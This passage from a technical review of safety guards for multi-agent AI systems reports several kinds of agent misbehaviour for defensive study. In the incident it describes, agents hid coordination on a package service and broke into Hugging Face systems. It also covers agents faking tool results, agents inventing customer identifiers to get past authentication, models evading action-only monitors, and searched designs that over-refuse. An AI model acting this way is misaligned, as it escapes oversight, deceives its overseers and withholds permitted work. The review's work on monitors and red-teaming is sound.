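A guard that read only one agent's trajectory would also have struggled to see how large the project was. One coordinating agent sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board during its active periods, and the recipients passed parts of their work to others. When METR sampled 30 runs at random, nine of the agents had received work directly or indirectly from this coordinating agent.

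#### Where the response failed

OpenAI ran the test without its production safeguards to measure what the models could do. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, some warnings still reached its staff. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an earlier ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

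The service broke down on July 4. OpenAI removed the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on July 7, and agents set up a new board the next day. They broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19 and linked it to the break-in a day later.

A better message filter would not have fixed the problem with either alert. The June alert met the first condition for coverage, but the people who received it made the wrong decision. The July alert came six days after the break-in had ended.

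OpenAI later tested one of its production guards, a model that reviews tool calls needing elevated permissions, on records of the incident. Based on these preliminary tests, the guard would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI also says its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

The company made both findings itself, with hindsight, and they concern verdicts more than responses. Staff would still have had to act on the alert, which they didn't do in June. The independent investigation can't settle the matter. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, notes in a summary with the same title that the effectiveness of safeguards was outside its scope.

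The incident also raises doubts about the records that guards read. METR found that agents had faked some tool results in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only in small tests. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately use. If a guard judges trajectories, the developer needs a record that the agents can't edit, such as the kernel record in *guardscope*.

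METR's numbers are approximate. Its investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The data was also missing a small part of the communication of the agents being studied.

### Unclear policies and wrong verdicts

Two surveys describe what happens once an event reaches a check. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* covers 128 papers published between 2023 and October 2025. Dantas and colleagues searched the literature in May 2026 and reviewed 38 studies on how developers state, verify and enforce safety requirements for agents.

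#### Unclear criteria

According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape*, guards block legitimate work partly because their detectors are inaccurate, but more importantly because nobody has clearly defined which data and instructions are safe. In the office task, a department's total pay is harmless if 50 people work there but private if only one person does. An instruction to "protect personal data" doesn't tell a guard how to distinguish these cases. Without a clearer definition, lost constraints, overreach and harmful combinations can still occur.

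Later designs, such as MAS-Guard's charters and Hong and colleagues' rules in code, narrow the gap for agents with a limited job if someone who knows the work writes down the details. The gap remains wide for a general-purpose assistant that might receive any request.

#### Rules that mean something else

Writing the details down doesn't help if a language model mistranslates them into formal rules. Dantas and colleagues consider this translation step the main bottleneck. On Planetarium, a benchmark for translating descriptions of planning problems into a formal language, 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations were formally valid, but only 24.8% had the intended meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. For temporal logic, the kind of language ShieldAgent uses, between 44.4% and 86.1% of translations had the intended meaning, depending on how the system resolved ambiguities.

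Suppose an office rule requires a check for one-person departments before the totals go out. A bad translation might require only that the check happen at some point in the run. The guard would then enforce the wrong rule without error, and the agents could send a private salary before doing the check.

These figures overstate the problem for a current system, because GPT-4o is old and planning problems are harder to translate than many safety rules. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* also narrows the gap by using a model to compare draft rules with the user's intent before the run. A person can inspect the result, but still has to notice that the word "before" is missing.

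#### Errors in both directions

Guards that rely on a model often fail against attackers who adapt to them, while fixed rules take a lot of human work and transfer poorly to new situations. *The Attack and Defense Landscape* reports that both kinds therefore miss real attacks and block legitimate work. Coverage is weakest when agents obey harmful instructions or are compromised, because both failures involve an attacker who can try again.

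StepGuard and FIDES only partly narrow this gap, because StepGuard's tests didn't include attackers who adapt and FIDES gives up a lot of utility. The problem may also grow as models improve. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that recent models evade monitors more often than earlier models did when the monitors see only the models' actions.

Adding guards can also create errors. *The Attack and Defense Landscape* gives the example of a filter that cleans incoming text and removes safety instructions that a later guard needs. The calculation with two guards assumed that the second left the first unchanged. That may not hold, so a developer has to test the guards together.

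The same survey compared the defences in six open-source agents, three for coding and three for browsing the web. All six had at least partial output guardrails and some monitoring, but none had information-flow control or formal verification. Only the coding agents asked people to approve actions, and only two of the web agents filtered their input, even though web pages are an obvious place for planted instructions. Agents change quickly, so the current versions may have more defences.

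### Late responses and short horizons

An accurate guard may still fail the fourth condition if it is slow. *The Attack and Defense Landscape* reports that output guardrails take more time and computation than input guardrails, because they must wait for the model's output and usually have more to process. Information-flow control can also be slow, especially if the system runs the model several times to find out which input influenced a decision.

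The time that checks take affects coverage of every failure mode, because a developer who finds them too slow will skip some or, as in MAS-Guard, set a deadline after which events go through unchecked. Dantas and colleagues found usable timing figures for only one of six enforcement systems, AgentSpec. StepGuard's published timings have since narrowed this gap for model-based checks.

Asking a person to decide brings a different delay, and people decide less well as the number of requests rises. Users who face constant prompts may approve risky actions without reading them, and users who know little about security may reject harmless ones. *The Attack and Defense Landscape* mentions a system that learns a user's preferences and predicts their answer, so it can ask less often. However, a user's approval of 50 emails to colleagues doesn't extend to a 51st that contains salaries.

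#### Guards that look only a few steps ahead

Monitoring an agent as it runs is the most mature approach that Dantas and colleagues found, but its guarantees cover only single actions or short sequences. A monitor can't verify actions that the agent hasn't generated yet. Methods that verify a whole plan in advance have handled only 5 to 30 actions, while a long programming task may involve hundreds. Neither approach rules out skipped checks or harmful combinations of actions in long tasks, because these failures can depend on steps that are far apart.

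ProbGuard and JANUS narrow the gap by forecasting where a run is heading, though neither can guarantee that the forecast is right. Agent-C, another system in the review, gives a stronger assurance for rules about the order of steps, such as verifying a customer's identity before opening the account. If a tool call would break a rule, Agent-C intervenes while the model is still writing it and makes the model write one that complies.

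With Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance with such rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and the share of tasks it completed rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. The tests covered retail and airline bookings, where the tools and rules are known in advance. Agent-C replaces only one action at a time, so it doesn't repair a plan whose later steps have become unsafe.

Hand-built teams have an advantage here because their developers fix at least some of the routes before any run. AgentProof, a system that supports four common frameworks, reads a team's layout from its code, turns it into a graph and checks every possible route against the developer's rules. In the office task, it could confirm that no route reaches the mail tool without passing a person who approves the email.

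In a test of 18 workflows, AgentProof found structural defects in 27% and violations of a rule about human approval in 55%. The check takes less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. It can guarantee that the approval step exists, which addresses one kind of skipped check, but it guarantees nothing about routes that the planner invents during the run or the judgement of the person who approves.

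### Safe actions and safe tasks

Blocking unsafe actions doesn't ensure that the user gets a safe result. To measure this, Dantas and colleagues use the safe success rate:

safe success rate = tasks completed correctly without breaking a safety rule / all tasks

If a guard blocks an email to the wrong colleague and the right one never receives the totals, the guard has prevented an unsafe action, but the task has still failed. The safe success rate counts that run as a failure. It also counts a run as a failure if the totals arrive along with individual salaries.

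Sah, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested customer-service agents on τ-Bench. Their guard blocked up to 94% of the actions that broke a rule, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. After a block, an agent often made up customer identifiers to get past authentication. The guard blocked those attempts too, and the agent kept trying until the task failed. The researchers call this loss of completed tasks the "verifier tax".

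The finding is a useful warning, but the 5% may not apply to other systems. The study used two fairly small open-weight models, with 20 billion and 9 billion parameters, and such models would fail many of these tasks without a guard. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low because nobody has repeated the experiment.

Hong and colleagues report much more encouraging results on τ²-Bench, a later version of the same benchmark. GPT-5 completed 70% of tasks with their guardrails on, so its safe success rate was at most 70%, and lower if the agent broke any of the nine rules that the code didn't enforce.

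The two experiments used different models and guards, so they can't show which difference mattered most. One plausible explanation is the feedback the agent received after a block. Hong and colleagues' code returned a reason that the agent could use. Agent-C, which also raised task completion, supplies a permitted action directly. An agent told only that an action failed has more reason to guess.

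Made-up identifiers are a separate gap. Of the seven systems that Dantas and colleagues compared, six didn't address false credentials at all, and Agent-C only partly addressed them. Dantas and colleagues recommend checking every identifier against a trusted record. Some of Hong and colleagues' rules already do something similar for airline tickets. In the office task, a lookup in the staff directory would stop the mail agent from inventing a plausible address, and a limit on retries would stop it from guessing until it found a real one.

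Dantas and colleagues propose comparing guards on three measures: the share of safety requirements that the rules can express, the safe success rate, and the time the guard adds. A developer would set a minimum share and a maximum added time, then choose the guard with the highest safe success rate. None of the 38 studies reports all three measures consistently for the same tasks.

Even a full set of these measures could miss a failure of reach. If evaluators count only the violations in the harness's log, they will mark a task as safe when the harm occurred through a path the harness doesn't record. The comparison also needs an independent record of what happened.

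### Which checks have faced which failures

Dantas and colleagues also recorded which safety problems the seven systems had been tested on. Five had been tested on rules about the order of steps, but only LlamaFirewall had been tested on resistance to attackers. None had been fully tested on problems that arise between agents, though AgentProof came closest, with partial testing.

Teams are also harder to verify in theory. Verifying a single agent's model against certain standard kinds of rule takes time that grows polynomially with the model's size, but for several agents running together the problem is PSPACE-complete, so no efficient general method is known. No algorithm can determine in every case what a group of agents could bring about together if each agent remembers the past but can't see the others' states. Tests can still provide evidence where proof is impractical or impossible,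 and MAS-Guard's lower attack success rate on team benchmarks narrows the gap.

One person did the review's original screening, and a later check found ten eligible papers that the search had missed, including those on GuardAgent and ShieldAgent. Dantas and colleagues graded nine main claims, two as moderate certainty and seven as very low.

The next table therefore draws on a wider set of guards and shows how four types of check cover the eight failure modes in the working list. "Tested" means researchers ran such a guard on cases of the failure, whether or not it did well. "Argued" means the check's input or rules should reveal the failure, but no experiment has tested that failure separately. "Absent" means these guards provide neither a test nor a reason to expect that the check would reveal the failure.

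| Failure mode | Plan check | Action check using a model | Message check or watching agent | Rule in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost constraint | Argued | Tested, with little effect (OSGuard) | Argued | Argued |
| Invented detail | Absent | Tested together with other errors (GuardianAgentBench) | Tested in debates (GUARDIAN) | Tested on totals (Dubey) |
| Skipped or ignored check | Argued | Tested together with other errors (GuardianAgentBench) | Argued | Tested (Agent-C) |
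| Runaway repetition | Absent | Tested together with other errors (GuardianAgentBench) | Absent | Argued |
| Overreach | Tested with inserted risks (Safiron) | Tested (GuardAgent) | Tested under attack (MAS-Guard) | Tested (Hong and colleagues) |
| Harmful instruction obeyed | Argued, for the user's own requests | Tested (StepGuard) | Tested (MAS-Guard) | Tested (FIDES) |
| Compromised agent | Absent | Argued | Tested (Guardian Agent) | Argued |
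| Harmful combination | Tested together with other risks (Safiron) | Tested (G-CARB) | Tested in two staged cases (SentinelAgent) | Argued |

Attacks and overreach have the most direct tests. Repeating a step is the most common failure in MAST, but the only test here mixes it with other errors, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from stopping repetition. Some empty cells don't matter much. A plan check can't catch invented totals, because it runs before any agent queries the database, and a limit on repeated calls probably needs less testing than a guard that judges meaning.

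Lost constraints are the more serious gap, because they can expose private data even when there is no attacker and no suspicious text. In the one relevant test, OSGuard's, the guard prevented few of the unsafe completions. Researchers could test the other checks fairly easily by taking ordinary requests that contain an explicit limit, deleting the limit when the planner hands the work on, and counting how often each guard detects the omission.

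## How hand-made safety arrangements compare with searched ones

Developers who build a team of agents by hand have to decide where to put the safety checks, usually with little evidence that one place is better than another. Researchers have started using search programs to make this decision, and the results help show whether developers choose well.

### What developers do about risk

*The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, June 2026) reports interviews with 35 IBM developers who build agent products. Each developer chose one risk their team had tried to reduce, then described its causes, its consequences and the team's measures against it.

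| Measure | Developers who described it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflows, responses or output formats | 15 | A team replaced an adaptable agent with a predefined workflow |
| Validation of actions | 14 | A validator agent checks whether an explanation matches the recommended steps |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 11 | The system masks sensitive information |
| Access control | 9 | The agent can't use a confidential sales database together with Google Search |
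| Narrow tools | 8 | Each tool has one specific purpose |
| Human approval | 7 | The user confirms before the agent runs a delete function |
| Time limits | 3 | The harness stops an agent after too many attempts |

These counts are minimums, because a team may use measures that its developer didn't mention. Most of the measures limit the agent's freedom to act, and 12 developers said such limits also made the product less useful.

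Seventeen of the 35 developers worried that their controls were inconsistent, often because the controls ran on language models. One said that a validator agent adds another point of failure. Ten had trouble assessing the risks, for example because nobody could say what a correct answer would be. The study therefore shows what developers do, but not whether they put their checks in good places. All 35 worked for one company and already had experience with these risks, so they may be more careful than most.

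*Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) provides more direct evidence that hand-built workflows contain mistakes. It presents APSIS, a program that checks a workflow's code for logic flaws before the workflow runs. APSIS found 36 previously unknown bugs in real workflows.

### How a search program designs a team

In automated design, a language model proposes an arrangement of agents, and a program runs it on test tasks and scores it. The model then uses the scores to propose the next arrangement. AFlow is a well-known example.

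A search optimizes a design only for what it scores, which may not include safety. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports an experiment in which AFlow ran for 20 rounds to make a workflow better at programming. When the workflow was then tested on harmful programming requests, its refusal rate had fallen from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the attack success rate had risen from 54.4% to 83.1%. The new workflow generated three answers independently and combined them, so a developer reading it would have seen nothing suspicious. This was one experiment with one model, but it shows that a searched design isn't automatically safer.

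### MaMa adds an attacker to the search

Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026), in *MaMa*, made safety part of the score. They also created the BAD-ACTS benchmark and its Guardian Agent defence. Their search uses two models. The Meta-Agent, GPT-5.1, designs the team, and the Meta-Adversary, Qwen3-32B, attacks it by taking over one agent and rewriting its instructions. The attacker can't change the tools or the message routes. Each round works as follows:

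1. The program picks an earlier design, favouring those with high scores, and the Meta-Agent makes one change. It might add an agent, rewrite an agent's instructions or write a new tool.
2. The team does its normal work ten times without an attacker, and a judge model rates the quality from 1 to 5.
3. The Meta-Adversary tries 25 attacks and learns from the strongest ones so far. Another judge rates the safety of each run from 1 to 5.
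4. The program stores the design, its scores and the five strongest attacks, which the Meta-Agent can study when it revises that design.

After 25 rounds, the program selects the design with the highest total:

score = average quality without an attack + *η* × average safety under the strongest attacks

The weight *η* was 1 in the experiments. Averaging over only the strongest attacks makes a large difference. A design that scores 5 against 20 attacks and 1 against the other five averages 4.2 over all 25, but only 1 over the strongest five.

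Nöther and colleagues compare the developer's position to that of the first player in a Stackelberg game, who commits to a strategy before the other player chooses the best reply. An attacker can likewise study the finished system before choosing where to strike.

In their illustrative case, the planner could send unfiltered instructions to the agents that take actions, so the Meta-Adversary took over the planner. The Meta-Agent responded by adding a safety agent to review and filter the planner's output. Direct attacks on the planner stopped working, so the Meta-Adversary attacked the action-taking agents instead, which did less damage.

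The filter acts as a plan check. In the office task, it could stop a hostile planner from ordering an email to a stranger, but it would not stop a hostile mail agent, which comes after the filter and has the mail tool. A developer who tested only the original attack might think the problem was solved.

#### The retest of Guardian Agents

MaMa's search began with simple hand-made teams that already limited each agent's tools. In the four BAD-ACTS environments, these teams' safety under the strongest attacks averaged between 1.5 and 3.2 out of 5. The teams MaMa produced scored between 3.8 and 4.6, and the quality of their work stayed about the same or improved.

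Nöther and colleagues then changed the attack so that the hostile agent had to make a specific agent take a specific harmful action. A fixed rule, rather than a judge, decided whether the attack had succeeded. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Environment | Starting team | Guardian Agents | MaMa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 56% | 52% | 17% |
| Personal assistant | 39% | 31% | 15% |
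| Article writing | 9.0% | 5.6% | 5.1% |
| Code | 47% | 45% | 25% |

MaMa's advantage was large everywhere except in article writing, where it was smaller than the variation between repeated evaluations. Guardian Agents reduced attacks by 4% to 38% relative to the starting team, compared with 27% to 63% in their original test. The starting teams here already had some protection, and the attackers may have been better at adapting.

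MaMa's results against prompt injections in tool outputs were mixed. In travel planning, 0.7% of attacks succeeded against MaMa and 10.2% against Guardian Agents. In the personal assistant, the rates were 24.5% and 29.9%. For code, they were 9.7% and 9.4%, while simply marking outside text as data lowered the rate to 7.9%. No injection worked in article writing, because those agents use their tools only at the end.

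#### One agent requests, another drafts, a third approves

The best designs often require at least three agents for an action. One requests it, another proposes the details, and a third approves it. In the office task, the planner would request the email, a drafting agent would write it, and an approver would check it before it was sent. A single hostile agent would then have to deceive the others.

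But the agents here all ran on the same model, so one trick might work on all of them. Some designs also tell the agents to watch each other and make up for any harm, for instance by sending an apology after another agent sends spam. An apology may be enough for spam but not for leaked salaries.

One design includes a "Checklist Agent", which tracks completed actions. Nöther and colleagues mention it as a way to improve quality, but it could also help with safety. In the office task, for example, it might detect that the temporary database access was still open.

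#### How fair is the comparison?

MaMa designed and tested each team in the same environment. The personal assistant's environment has a single to-do list of three errands: paying an electricity bill, adding a conference to the calendar and writing a shopping list. A design can fit such a narrow job very closely. Nöther and colleagues replaced the models behind the agents and the attacker and found that the teams stayed about as safe, but they didn't give a finished team a different job.

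The Guardian Agents baseline is the researchers' own earlier defence, and it uses the same general instruction in every environment. MaMa had 25 rounds to revise its designs and hundreds of attacks to learn from, so the comparison is between a tuned design and an untuned one. A better test of search against human skill would give a developer the same attack reports and number of revisions.

Much of the search's safety benefit probably comes from the attacks. When the researchers ran the search without the Meta-Adversary and scored teams only on quality, the teams it produced were much less safe. Developers can also attack their own systems, so they can get some of this benefit without a search program.

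Most of MaMa's teams stayed safe when the attacker controlled up to three agents, but they often became much less safe beyond that, when more than half the team could be hostile. Designing teams from the start to withstand more attacker-controlled agents reduced quality. For the personal assistant, quality fell from 3.4 when the design assumed one such agent to 1.5 when it assumed three, while safety rose only from 4.0 to 4.2. For code, both scores fell.

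A search is also slow. The 875 runs needed for each environment took between two and almost five days on two high-end graphics processors. OpenAI's models cost the researchers only $72 in total, so the delay is a bigger obstacle than the price, especially if the developer has to repeat the search whenever the team's tools change.

### Do other searches beat experts?

*EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger comparison because it kept its test tasks separate from the search and used other researchers' defences as baselines. Its program writes a safety policy and enforcement code for each pairing of a model with a kind of job. Across 15 pairings, the success rate of harmful user requests fell from 50.9% to 12.6%, and that of injections fell from 40.4% to 7.4%. Utility fell only from 83.1% to 79.8%. Progent, an expert-designed defence, was about as safe but had a utility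 of 56.4%. Two other defences, CaMeL and DRIFT, let through more than 44% of harmful requests and 31% of injections.

The search also guarded against two kinds of false success. It measured legitimate work separately, so a design couldn't win by refusing everything. A reviewing model that never saw the test tasks rejected rules that depended on accidental details, such as a file's name.

But Li and colleagues used each expert defence unchanged for every model and job, so their results mainly support fitting a defence to its setting. The searched designs differed a lot. Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed only a light policy and two checks that used a model's judgement, while GLM-5, a less safe model, needed more fixed rules and a record of where data came from. In finance, the harness had to keep a record of past transactions, because trades that are each allowed can add up to market manipulation.

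Language models can also design a harness in one attempt, without testing it. In *HARDE*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked two models to do this. On AgentDyn, GPT-5.4's design cut utility from 92.5% to 58.2%, while Claude Opus 4.7's kept it at 93.4%. The researchers' own search, which revised its designs after each test, reached 93.7%. A design made in one attempt may be excellent, but it has to be tested to find out.

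#### AgentBreeder and designs that refuse

In *AgentBreeder*, Rosser and Foerster (2025) used an evolutionary search that started from seven hand-made arrangements. Over 20 generations, a model changed or combined the most promising ones. The researchers ran the search three times, each time scoring safety together with a different test of ability, and report an average safety gain of 79.4%.

That average covers very different results. The safest starting arrangement scored 40.8 out of 100 for safety, and the selected designs scored 86.0, 84.4 and 49.2. The two large gains came with lower scores on other measures. The design that scored 86.0 for safety scored 62.0 in reading comprehension, compared with 78.0 for the best starting arrangement. The design that scored 84.4 for safety scored 76.0 for helpfulness, about ten points below the starting arrangements. The third design had no such drop,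 but its safety score rose by only about a fifth.

Some designs scored well for safety by refusing requests. One reached 95.2, but its helpfulness was 43% lower because it often said it couldn't help. Rosser and Foerster excluded such designs from the average, which they could do only because they measured helpfulness separately. The agents in these tests answered questions and didn't use tools, so the results provide little evidence about agents that send emails or make payments.

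Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRAS*, found the same tension between robustness and accuracy. Attacks lowered accuracy by 2.1 percentage points with their searched designs and by 14.3 with AFlow's, which had no safety goal. But when they gave robustness more weight in the search, the agents became defensive and less accurate. The search also produced designs that required corroboration before a risky tool call, much like the approval step in MaMa's teams.

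### The arrangement alone can change safety

The way a developer divides work among agents can affect how often the team carries out harmful requests, even without any dedicated checks. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested 13 arrangements on the same tasks. The table shows the share of harmful tasks that GPT-4o completed in six of them.

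| Arrangement | Browser | Coding | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Coordinator and one worker | 5.0% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
| Coordinator and two specialists | 38.0% | 25.6% | 4.5% |
| Coordinator and four specialists | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain of four specialists | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Four specialists without a coordinator | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

No arrangement was safest everywhere. The chain did worst at coding, perhaps because a design stage makes a harmful request look like an ordinary specification. In the browser, a coordinator with two specialists completed 3.8 times as many harmful tasks as a single agent. It also completed slightly more of the legitimate tasks (95.2% against 92.9%), so a developer who measured only performance would have chosen the more dangerous arrangement.

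Newer models were much less sensitive to the arrangement. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks and none of the coding tasks in any arrangement. Hagag and colleagues studied only harmful requests from users and didn't test monitor agents or other guardrails, which might change the ranking. In a summary of their work, they say they can't fully explain why the effects differ in direction, and they advise developers to test their own system.

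*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found much smaller effects on average. Six models answered questions that tested bias, truthfulness, flattery and excessive refusal. Putting the models in a multi-agent arrangement lowered the average safety score by 0.8 percentage points. An arrangement that split each question into parts lowered it by 7.3 points, partly because most of the agents no longer saw the multiple-choice answers. The choice of arrangement explained 0.5% of the variation in results, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%.

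The two studies are compatible, because answering a question badly is different from carrying out a harmful task with tools. Averages can hide large differences between models. On the flattery test, splitting the questions made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. *HarnessRisk* (2026) found that models' safety rankings changed markedly between harnesses. A developer therefore can't rely on a model's published safety score, or on another team's success with the same layout.

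### What a developer can copy by hand

MaMa's procedure is the most useful thing to copy. A developer of the office team could replace the planner's instructions with hostile ones, try several attacks and record the worst result, then do the same with the database agent and the mail agent. The developer would then address the worst attack and rerun everything, including the ordinary tasks, making only one change at a time to see which ones help. Keeping some tasks aside until the end, as Li and colleagues did, shows whether the fixes work only on familiar examples.

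The three-agent pattern is also easy to build, but code has to enforce the approval. If approval is just a message, a hostile mail agent could claim to have it or change the address afterwards. The mail tool should therefore send a message only if the approver has recorded its approval of that exact text and recipient, and only the approver should be able to write that record. Like other checks, the approver needs the user's original request. The developer can require approval only for actions that are hard to reverse. MaMa's tests used hostile agents, so they don't show whether an approver would also catch accidental mistakes.

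*Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) describes a system that learns from its failures both fixed rules and policies to guide a model's judgement. Against attackers who adapted over several turns, the combination didn't always do better than the learned policies alone. One suggested reason is that the rules stopped the obvious attacks, which left the policies with fewer failures to learn from. A developer who improves a judge's instructions by hand could have the same problem, and can avoid it by sometimes testing the judge with the rules switched off.

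*Code as Agent Harness* (2026) recommends treating any automated change to a harness like a change to safety-critical software, with tests for old failures and a way to undo it. The same precautions suit changes made by hand, including a change of model. In HARDE, design advice learned with one monitor model worked less well with another, so a developer who replaces the approver's model should repeat the attacks before trusting the new one.
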